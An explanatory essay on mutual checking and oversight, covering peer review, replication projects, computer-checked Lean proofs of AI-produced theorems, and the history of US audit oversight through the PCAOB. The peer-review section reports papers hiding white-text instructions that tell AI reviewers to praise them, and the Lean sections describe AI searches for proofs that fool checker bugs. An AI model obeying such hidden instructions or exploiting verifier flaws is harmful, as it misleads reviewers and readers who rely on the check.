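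Field studies provide weaker evidence of cause and effect than experiments do. Communities whose members monitor each other well may also be smaller, more stable or more trusting, and any of these could explain their success. But field studies can cover decades of monitoring with people's livelihoods at stake, which no experiment has done.

*Who guards the guardians?* (Lazega) studied the network of relationships in a medium-sized corporate law firm in the northeastern United States, where partners policed one another. The partners were formally equal and depended on one another, so each could be tempted to do less than a fair share. Lazega found that they dealt with this early and informally by having particular partners, chosen with status in mind, put pressure on a colleague on the firm's behalf.

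The partners had therefore recreated some of the hierarchy that their formal equality seemed to rule out. This may protect whoever delivers the criticism, since a colleague is less likely to retaliate against a senior partner. But it also gives a few people more influence over everyone else, and Lazega's subtitle refers to protecting the system "from its own oligarchs". The study covers a single firm, so we can't tell from it how often such protection works.

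### From small groups to large institutions

Group size matters even in the laboratory. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* reports that in pilot experiments, most groups of five contained no free riders and rarely needed punishment, while groups of ten nearly always contained some. Even the large experiment by Alsobay and colleagues had groups of no more than 20. A ministry or a bank has thousands of members, most of whom never meet and cannot talk things over.

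One advantage of large institutions is that they can make revenge harder. In a village or a group of four, people can usually guess who complained. An institution with many employees can take reports anonymously or bring in a checker from another city. It would then resemble the version of Denant-Boemont and colleagues' game in which players couldn't see who had punished them. Contributions were highest in that version.

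A more serious difference is who suffers when checking fails. Free riders in these experiments take money from the people who can punish them, and a cheating fisher takes fish from the neighbours. The victims' anger helps motivate them to check. When a food inspector passes a dirty kitchen, customers fall ill and the inspector's colleagues lose nothing. The inspectors may even be better off if nobody checks. Evidence from working institutions, including a trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, is more relevant to checkers whose mistakes harm outsiders.

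## Peer review and replication in science

Science has millions of members and nobody in charge, so it shows what mutual checking can do on a large scale. Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962) explained how such a system could keep its standards. Polanyi wrote that each scientist understands only a tiny part of science but can usually also judge work in neighbouring areas. An astronomer can judge some physics, a physicist some chemistry and a chemist some medicine. These overlapping areas of competence form chains that cover all of science.

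Authority in this system is "established between scientists, not above them". Unlike a student with a supervisor, an independent scientist has no superior. Scientists still have a good deal of power over one another, because their shared opinion determines who gets university posts and grants, which papers journals print and which textbooks do well. This lets them penalize the faults they find in one another's work.

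Polanyi mentions that each scientist in these chains endorses most of the others' opinions "at second hand", but he does not treat this as the weakness it is. An astronomer who trusts medical research because chemists seem to trust it adds no new evidence that the research is sound. If standards slip in one field, only scientists in neighbouring fields are well placed to notice, and they have their own work to do. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion is sometimes wrong and can suppress good unorthodox work for a time. He thought the risk worth taking because cranks and frauds would otherwise swamp the journals.

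Polanyi also gives an example of how little checking may take place. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. Polanyi says this result, if true, was more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find nothing wrong with the experiments, but they didn't believe the result and didn't think it worth repeating. Polanyi thinks they missed nothing by ignoring it. Asking whether a result is plausible takes much less work than repeating the experiment, and it serves scientists well as long as their shared beliefs are right, but if those beliefs are wrong, scientists will all tend to reject the same true results and accept the same false ones.

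### How to tell whether a replication was competent

In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that even repeating an experiment may not settle a dispute. His main case was the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, but this counted against Weber only if their detectors worked. A working detector finds waves when they are present, so physicists had to know whether Weber was right before they could tell which detectors worked.

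Collins called this the experimenters' regress. It doesn't arise when everyone agrees on what success looks like. Collins had also studied scientists trying to build a new kind of laser. They often failed, even with written instructions, but they always knew whether they had succeeded, because a working laser could vaporise concrete.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that people could judge the wave detectors without first deciding whether there were waves to detect. Physicists fed pulses of known energy into the detectors, and the critics' method of analysis picked up more of these pulses than Weber's did. Weber had also made mistakes that anyone could recognise. He reported matching signals from two distant detectors, but a time-zone mix-up meant he had compared recordings made about four hours apart.

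Collins answered that planted pulses are a fair test only if real waves affect the detector in the same way. Weber's supporters could dispute that assumption, but it is much narrower than the original question, and physicists can investigate it separately.

The scientists who ran the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors planted fake signals to test themselves, much as airports test security screeners with fake images of bombs. In September 2010, a few of them put a fake wave into the data. Their colleagues analysed it and drafted a paper before learning, six months later, that it was fake. LIGO detected a real wave in 2015.

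### What reviewers miss

Before publishing a paper, a journal usually sends it to a few specialists for peer review. Journal editors can plant faults too, to test how many these reviewers catch. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two of the eight on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Some reviewers had to sign their reports, which might have made them more careful or more afraid of offending the authors, and some weren't told the authors' names. Neither condition affected how many errors they found.

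Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) gave 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper. Some then received training, which had little effect.

Journals use several reviewers partly so that one can catch what another misses. If each finds 29% of the major errors, and every error is equally hard to find, three independent reviewers will miss about 36% of them. But some errors are much easier to find than others. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, the most noticed error was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported. If three of the nine errors were easy, with 60% of reviewers finding each, and the other six were hard, with 13% finding each, the average reviewer would still find 2.58 errors. But three reviewers together would miss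 46%, because they would tend to miss the same hard errors even without talking to each other.

Much of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a paper is good enough, which, unlike spotting a planted error, has no known right answer. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested how far this decision depends on who does the reviewing. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and they disagreed on 43, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If the committees had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%, so their agreement was better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

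When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and a different committee would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence later followed up the 2014 papers and found that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. Among accepted papers, a higher score did not predict more citations.

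These two experiments measure consistency, not accuracy. Two committees may disagree only because the paper was borderline, and two committees with the same fashionable tastes could agree and both be wrong.

### Reviews written by AI

Agreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence if they consulted the same AI model. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) that AI models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at four machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and classed 21% as entirely AI-written. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of text and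 the second is a share of reviews.

A careful reviewer can use an AI model to tidy up the English without weakening the check. But if two of a paper's three reviewers paste it into the same model and submit the result, the paper has received something closer to two reviews than three. Authors can also exploit reviewers' reliance on AI. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported finding papers from 14 institutions with hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, that told AI models to review them favourably. One such instruction might influence every reviewer who relied on a model that followed it.

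AI models can also check the reviewers. In a randomised trial with more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a model gave some reviewers private feedback on vague or mistaken comments, and 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews.

### Repeating published studies

A reviewer sees only what the authors wrote, so even a perfect reviewer can't tell whether a result would replicate. In the early 2010s, the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues set out to test this by repeating 100 psychology studies. Their results matched the originals 39% of the time (The New York Times, 2026).

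Collins's problem soon arose when Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2016) objected that some of the replications differed too much from the original studies. In one case, the original researchers had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. The original researchers had endorsed the plans for 69% of the replications. About 60% of these succeeded, compared with 15% of the rest. Gilbert and colleagues took this to mean that bad plans had caused many of the failures. Nosek's side pointed out that researchers might also withhold their endorsement because they doubted their own finding.

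*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2020) tested these explanations with ten of the studies whose replication plans the original researchers had not endorsed. Experts reviewed and improved the plans before anyone collected data, and several laboratories then ran both versions. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the typical effect was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the improved ones. Bad plans therefore don't explain most of the missing effects in these ten studies.

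Reviewing the plan in advance also partly answers the experimenters' regress. People who don't yet know the result can't use it to decide whether the experiment was competent. They can still disagree about the plan, and someone who dislikes the result can still find fault with the plan afterwards, but they will have to explain why they didn't mention the fault before.

SCORE, the newest large project in the social sciences, adopted this practice. The programme involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), repeated work from 164 papers in 54 journals. Most of the samples were large enough that the replications would almost certainly detect an effect as big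 as the original.

| Project | What it repeated | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nosek and colleagues | 100 psychology studies | 39% |
| SCORE | 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences | 49% |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 47 biomedical experiments | 15% to 45%, depending on the criterion |

The SCORE figure counts a replication as a success if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. About 40% of papers showed no significant effect when replicated, and about 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median effect size was 0.10 in the replications, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Some shrinkage is expected because the project repeated only positive results, which are more likely to have been inflated by chance.

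Other definitions of success give quite different answers. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 of them, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous method pools the old data with the new, so a strong original result can make up for a weak replication. Some of the strictest methods count a replication as a failure even if its effect is significantly larger than the original's. Researchers can therefore agree on the data and still disagree about how many papers replicated.

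Researchers can also disagree about what counts as a replication. If a 2009 study showed American voters pictures of President Obama, a replication today could use Obama, the current president, or, if the participants live in another country, that country's leader. Tyner and colleagues say that the choice depends on which features of the original study matter, and that calling a study a replication means taking a theoretical position on which ones do. They don't think any single verdict matters much in the long run, because evidence from many studies accumulates. This seems right for questions that people keep studying, but most papers never receive that much attention.

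A successful replication can also be wrong. If both teams use the same faulty questionnaire, they may find the same effect and misinterpret it in the same way.

### Who pays to check

Anyone who relies on a finding benefits when somebody repeats the study, but the replicator does the work. Unlike the auditors in Levine and Modica's circle, scientists rarely suffer for failing to check a colleague's work. Tyner and colleagues describe a research culture that rewards new and interesting findings and discourages correcting errors. A replicator who contradicts a senior colleague may also have that colleague review their work later.

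Money for large replication projects has often come from people with some other purpose. DARPA, a US military research agency, funded SCORE. According to The New York Times, a DARPA official wondered whether AI could predict which studies to trust, and needed many more replications to find out. The Brazilian project received R$1 million, about $275,000, from the Serrapilheira Institute, a private funder of science. eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research* reported a plan to repeat 60 to 100 experiments in at least three laboratories each. The grant would have covered about $900 to $1,500 for each repeat. The organisers expected results in 2021 but released results for 47 experiments in 2025.

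Even with a large budget, checking covers a small part of the literature. The SCORE team started with a pool of 3,900 papers, found 1,500 eligible for replication, started on 198 and finished 164. Volunteers chose studies partly based on the time and equipment they had, so expensive studies may have gone unreplicated. A scientist who publishes a doubtful result today still has little reason to expect that anyone will try to replicate it.

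Polanyi's chains of mutual control therefore work mainly through reputation and plausibility. The most systematic evidence of how well they work has come from special projects, some of which depended on outside funding.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Strulovici points out that psychology experiments use up some of their evidence, because people who have taken part in one are no longer good subjects for repeating it. A mathematical proof can be rechecked, but a long one can exhaust its reviewers. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and that a computer usually does the checking. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to produce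 a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines, in 11 days.

Mathematicians mostly write computer-checked proofs in a language called Lean. A small part of the Lean software, the kernel, checks every proof. People who trust the kernel and know what the theorem states don't have to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

It can be hard to know what a formal theorem states. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who knows Lean could spot this error. But a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed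 to have checked them all carefully. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof of it exists. A proof counts as evidence because someone who tries to prove a wrongly stated theorem will often find that it is false or suspiciously easy to prove.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the one readers expect. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. The written argument may also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof that came with it. In such a case, Lean confirms the theorem but doesn't check the written argument.

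### Checking the kernel

Lean's kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, which Kumar had produced with AI assistance. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, accepted the disproof.

Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the Lean kernel and Nanoda had unrelated bugs, and the false proof passed through both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but the test used a week-old version. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design.

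Two checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely fail on the same proof by accident. Multiplying their error rates gives the chance that both fail if their errors are random, but it gives the wrong answer when somebody is looking for a proof that fools both. AI models have become good at this kind of search, though Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen one exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

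The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubted that extra checkers were worth having, and wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from a false theorem that somebody had believed, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses.

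Lean's developers also have a checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a contradiction. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the two programs support each other in a small circle. The circle still depends on things outside it. The proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche's code into a running program could also spoil the result, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust. The translation, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows the same checking method. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

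### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the AI model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a reviewer almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

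The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Their statement goes through four tests that Buzzard had set out nine days earlier:

1. **The formal statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
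2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same file.
3. **The code proves that statement and not a similar one.** Two separate tools compared them.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people.

Individual mathematicians published their own checks in enough detail for others to repeat them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, offers the whole proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download, which the program con-leche can check in under four minutes on a large computer. Sutherland also lists the runs that didn't work at first. An older version of con-leche couldn't read one kind of definition in the proof, and lean4lean reached its step limit in five places, then accepted them with a higher limit. None of the programs rejected the proof.

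Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein tested it with six kernels, and all six accepted it. The six kernels represent only about three separate designs. Two are versions of Lean's own kernel, and lean4lean follows that kernel's design closely. The second design is con-leche, of which con-ron is a translation, and the third is nanoda.

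Claude could also be a shared cause of error. It helped find the proof, wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and was used by both Sutherland and Rubinstein to run their checks. However, the checks relied on kernels, not on Claude's opinion of the proof. A kernel should produce the same result no matter who runs it, and anyone who suspects that Claude misreported a result can rerun the kernel without it. People also wrote some of the checkers before the proof existed.

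The kernels can't explain the proof or show why it matters. Rubinstein has used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide to the case of the original hypothesis, but the guide still takes some of its steps from the Lean code. Polanyi expected scientists to judge the plausibility, value and originality of one another's work, and a kernel replaces only part of the judgment of plausibility. It can do that only because the whole proof is in the file. A company's auditor, by contrast, vouches for things outside the accounts, such as stock in a warehouse and debts that customers may never pay, and is usually paid by the company.

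## The record of auditing: from firms reviewing each other to a public board

For about 25 years, audit firms in the United States reviewed one another's work. Arthur Andersen passed its review a month after its client Enron went bankrupt. A few months later, in 2002, Congress ended these reviews for the largest firms. The history of auditing therefore counts partly against mutual checking, at least as the firms practised it.

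A company's managers write its accounts, and they usually want the company to look healthy. Investors can't count the inventory themselves, so they rely on an auditor, an outside accountant who tests the accounts and gives an opinion on them. Many American companies already had audits when Congress began to require them in the 1930s, after the crash of 1929 exposed grossly inaccurate accounts.

An audit is for investors, but the company being audited pays for it. An auditor who objects to the accounts may lose the client, along with any consulting work. In 2000 Andersen earned about $1 million a week in audit and consulting fees from Enron, an energy trader, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001).

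### Firms that reviewed one another

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main association, set up the system of reviews in 1977, when senators were considering whether the government should regulate auditors. Every three years, each member firm had another firm examine a sample of its audits and its quality controls, which are its procedures for training staff, documenting audits and catching mistakes. The firm under review normally chose and paid its reviewer.

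The Public Oversight Board oversaw the reviewers. Its five members included former regulators and company chiefs, and its staff read the reviewers' working papers and sometimes went along on visits. The board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) records 368 reviews by firms in the year to mid-2001. Since 1978, the profession's review committee had made firms hire an outside consultant 137 times and ordered 55 early repeat reviews. The committee could also recommend expulsion, and one firm lost its membership in December 2001 for failing to make the changes it had promised.

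Some reviews were critical. When Ernst & Young reviewed McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller firm, it reported that offices McGladrey had recently taken over were not checking some audits thoroughly enough before releasing them.

Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, tested whether anyone found these reports useful. They found that audit firms gained clients after clean reports and lost clients after critical ones, so companies seem to have treated the reports as information about audit quality. This is evidence that the reviews were more than a formality, although companies could have been wrong to trust them.

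In its final report, the Public Oversight Board conceded that people saw the firms' reviews of each other as "clubby" and not rigorous enough. An outside panel had recommended in 2000 that reviewers treat the Board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client, but the profession's review committee refused.

The firms also funded the Board. In January 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules on auditors' independence. The SEC had already asked the Board to check whether other firms were breaking these rules. In May the firms' association told the Board that it would not pay for the checks. The largest firms then agreed to narrower checks, but 19 months later they still had not handed over documents the Board had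 been requesting since July 2001, and the checks never took place.

Levine and Modica's circle of auditors works only if its members cannot easily meet again and cancel the audits. The audit firms could cancel the checks on themselves by withholding a payment.

### Deloitte's review of Andersen

Deloitte & Touche was less than a week from the closing meeting of its review of Andersen when Enron announced, in November 2001, that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years. Deloitte postponed its conclusion and looked at a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron. It also examined Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transaction that had gone wrong at Enron.

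Deloitte did not examine the Enron audits themselves. Investors were already suing Andersen over them, and the profession's rules normally excluded such audits from review. The rule existed because a reviewer's criticisms could become evidence in court, but it also kept reviewers away from many of the audits most likely to be bad.

Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. At the start of January 2002, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a peer review by Deloitte. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*, Deloitte covered 240 audits for the year to 31 August 2001 and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. The August date was the end of the year under review, although CNN Money (2002) gave it as the date Andersen received the review, which would put the result months before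 Enron's collapse.

The opinion came with criticisms. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists weak documentation on some audits, poor communication with clients' audit committees, and shortcomings in the letters in which managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. None was serious enough to change the overall result.

Deloitte's clean opinion covered the reviewed firm's system of quality control and gave no assurance about any single audit, so Deloitte never said that the Enron audits were sound. But few investors would have known this, and the system was presumably not working well in Houston if it allowed those audits to happen.

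The Public Oversight Board provided an extra layer of oversight, but it did not help. Its staff spent about 700 hours watching Deloitte's review of Andersen, visited the Houston office and agreed with Deloitte's conclusion. The Board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been a partner at Andersen, though he had left 20 years earlier. Everyone followed the same rules about what to examine, so a second or third opinion could not make up for the audits left out of the review.

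In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. In *Rush to judgment*, Morrison (2004) argues that people blamed Andersen for Enron's collapse before they had the facts. Even if Morrison is right, the review could not have settled whether Andersen was to blame, because it left out the relevant audits.

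The Public Oversight Board voted to disband in January 2002, after learning that the SEC and the profession had been planning a new regulator without involving the Board. It recommended ending peer review for firms with more than 100 public clients and keeping the new body's funding out of the profession's control. Smaller firms would still have had peer review, but the new body would have chosen and paid the reviewers. So the Board objected partly to mutual checking and partly to the firms' control over it.

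### A board with its own inspectors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body with legal powers over auditors. Its own staff carry out yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspect other firms with public clients at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and read the working papers. The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing public companies, and cancel a firm's registration, which the firm needs to do such audits.

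The audit firms can't cut off the board's money, because public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts the 2026 total at $280.3 million for public companies and $25.7 million for brokers.

The PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection, but leaves out its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes them within a year. This gives firms a reason to cooperate, but keeps information from the public. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) that companies had changed auditors in response to the old peer reviews but did not do so in response to PCAOB reports. A more independent inspector may therefore have told investors less than the firms' rivals did.

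### Following the chain upwards

The PCAOB solved the problem of overseers who depend on the people they oversee, but it needs an overseer too. The chain above a set of company accounts looks like this:

| Who does the work | Who checks it | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Company managers | Audit firm | Refuse to approve the accounts |
| Audit firm | PCAOB | Inspect, publish faults, fine, bar |
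| PCAOB | SEC | Appoint and dismiss members, approve the budget and rules, change penalties |
| SEC | President, Congress and courts | Replace commissioners, change its funding or powers, overturn decisions |
| SEC's own accounts | Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Publish an audit opinion |
| GAO | Congress, a private accounting firm and foreign audit offices | Question its head, audit its accounts, review its methods |

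Part of this chain forms a circle. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, audits the SEC's accounts every year and hires a private accounting firm to audit its own. If that firm also audits public companies, the PCAOB inspects it, and the SEC oversees the PCAOB.

The circle provides less oversight than it appears to, because its members check different things. When GAO audits the SEC's accounts, it checks whether the SEC has recorded its income and spending correctly. The SEC could let the PCAOB neglect its inspections and still pass this audit. The PCAOB also publishes audited accounts, and those audits have the same limitation. GAO can also investigate how well the SEC does its job, usually at Congress's request, but the private firm that audits GAO's books does not examine the quality of those investigations.

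National audit offices have filled that gap by reviewing one another. In 2005 a team led by Canada's audit office reviewed GAO's work, and in 2010 a team led by Australia's office reviewed Canada's. The offices of Australia and New Zealand regularly review each other's audits. The chain therefore ends with two offices checking each other, an arrangement Levine and Modica avoided because two people can easily agree to stop checking.

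The Australian and New Zealand audit offices have less to gain from agreeing to go easy on each other than two audit firms would. They don't compete for clients, and neither funds the other. If one embarrasses the other, it is unlikely to lose much besides goodwill. But an office volunteers for a review and helps decide what it will cover, and the reviewers can't punish anybody. Their findings matter only if the office's own parliament or the press takes an interest. Audit offices also follow similar international standards, so reviewers may share the blind spots of the office they visit.

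The Supreme Court changed the SEC's oversight of the PCAOB in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010). A small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had criticised joined a lawsuit claiming that the board was unconstitutional. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC could dismiss PCAOB members only for serious faults, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause. By five votes to four, it ruled that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. The Court let the PCAOB continue but allowed the SEC to dismiss its members at will.

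Chief Justice Roberts summarized the case for hierarchy when he wrote that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". If everyone checks everyone else, voters may not know whom to blame when checking fails. But an overseer whom a superior can dismiss for any reason may hesitate to find faults that the superior would prefer to ignore.

### Stolen inspection plans

The PCAOB's own staff can also undermine its inspections. In 2015 the audit firm KPMG, which was doing badly in those inspections, hired Brian Sweet, who had helped to run them. Sweet brought confidential information, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Former colleagues gave KPMG the plans for the next two years. One of them was hoping for a job at the firm.

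Senior people at KPMG used the lists to have the chosen audits rechecked and their paperwork improved before the inspectors arrived. Inspections deter bad work largely because a firm doesn't know which audits the inspectors will choose. Rahman found the same dependence on secrecy in planted faults, where the worker can sell the monitor the secret instructions.

The scheme ended in 2017, when a KPMG partner who had been told about a coming inspection reported the leak within the firm. None of the bodies in the chain of oversight above KPMG had detected it. KPMG then informed the regulators and dismissed those involved. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for the scheme and for cheating on internal training exams.

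### Do inspections improve audits?

The best evidence that inspections work comes from a comparison of foreign auditors. The PCAOB has the right to inspect the auditors of foreign companies with shares on American exchanges, but for years China, Switzerland and several EU countries refused to let it in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors in those countries with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect.

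Auditors who faced inspection were more likely than other auditors to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. Lamoreaux found no such differences between the two groups before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspected auditors were better to start with. Countries that admit foreign inspectors could still have changed in other ways at the same time.

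China began admitting the inspectors in 2022. They first reported on KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. First inspections tend to go badly everywhere, and eight audits is a tiny sample, but the result is consistent with Lamoreaux's.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied how auditors respond when inspectors find fault with their work. Auditors of larger American companies also give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures that should stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts. In 2010 inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for this opinion in 46 of 309 audits, or 15%, and the rate rose to 22% the next year. DeFond and Lennox found that auditors with more of these deficiencies later became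 more likely to criticise the controls of clients whose accounts contained errors. This suggests that the audits improved, because the additional criticism fell on companies that seem to have deserved it. Fees also rose, so clients paid for some of the extra work.

Both studies show that inspection by an outsider with legal powers is better than no inspection. Neither compares the PCAOB with peer review, so they don't show whether a stricter form of peer review, in which firms could not choose their reviewers, would have done as well.

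### Changing who chooses and pays

Companies have continued to hire their own auditors under both peer review and the PCAOB. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when someone else hires the auditor. Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. As with company accounts, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

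The trial lasted two years and covered 473 factories. For about half of them, picked at random, four things changed:

- The organisers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back and repeated a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors chose numbers that would pass.

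Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups and reported more honestly in the group with the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Factories in that group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose if the regulator got accurate figures.

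The four changes were made together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. It does show that one extra layer of checkers can be enough to make a large difference if those checkers measure the pollution themselves and don't work for the factory. They can't measure the same smoke the auditor measured, but the factory usually keeps producing more, so they can come close to rechecking the auditor's reading. Researchers who badly wanted accurate data also oversaw the rechecking, and a permanent scheme would need somebody else with that motive.

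Company audits would be harder to reform in this way. A pollution auditor can take a reading in a day, but a financial auditor may need a year or more to understand a large bank. Assigning a new one at random would lose much of that knowledge. A central fund could still pay long-serving auditors, or a public body could choose them. Audit firms and their clients would probably resist both changes.

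### The board at the end of 2026

The PCAOB was nearly abolished in 2025. In May the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, then ruled that this was a change of policy rather than of the budget. The Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* explains that the provision would therefore have needed 60 votes. The Senate dropped it.

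The SEC could change the board without Congress. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC then replaced every member but one. New governments often do this, and the SEC had also removed a chair in 2021. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026 after a long career at Ernst & Young (EY).

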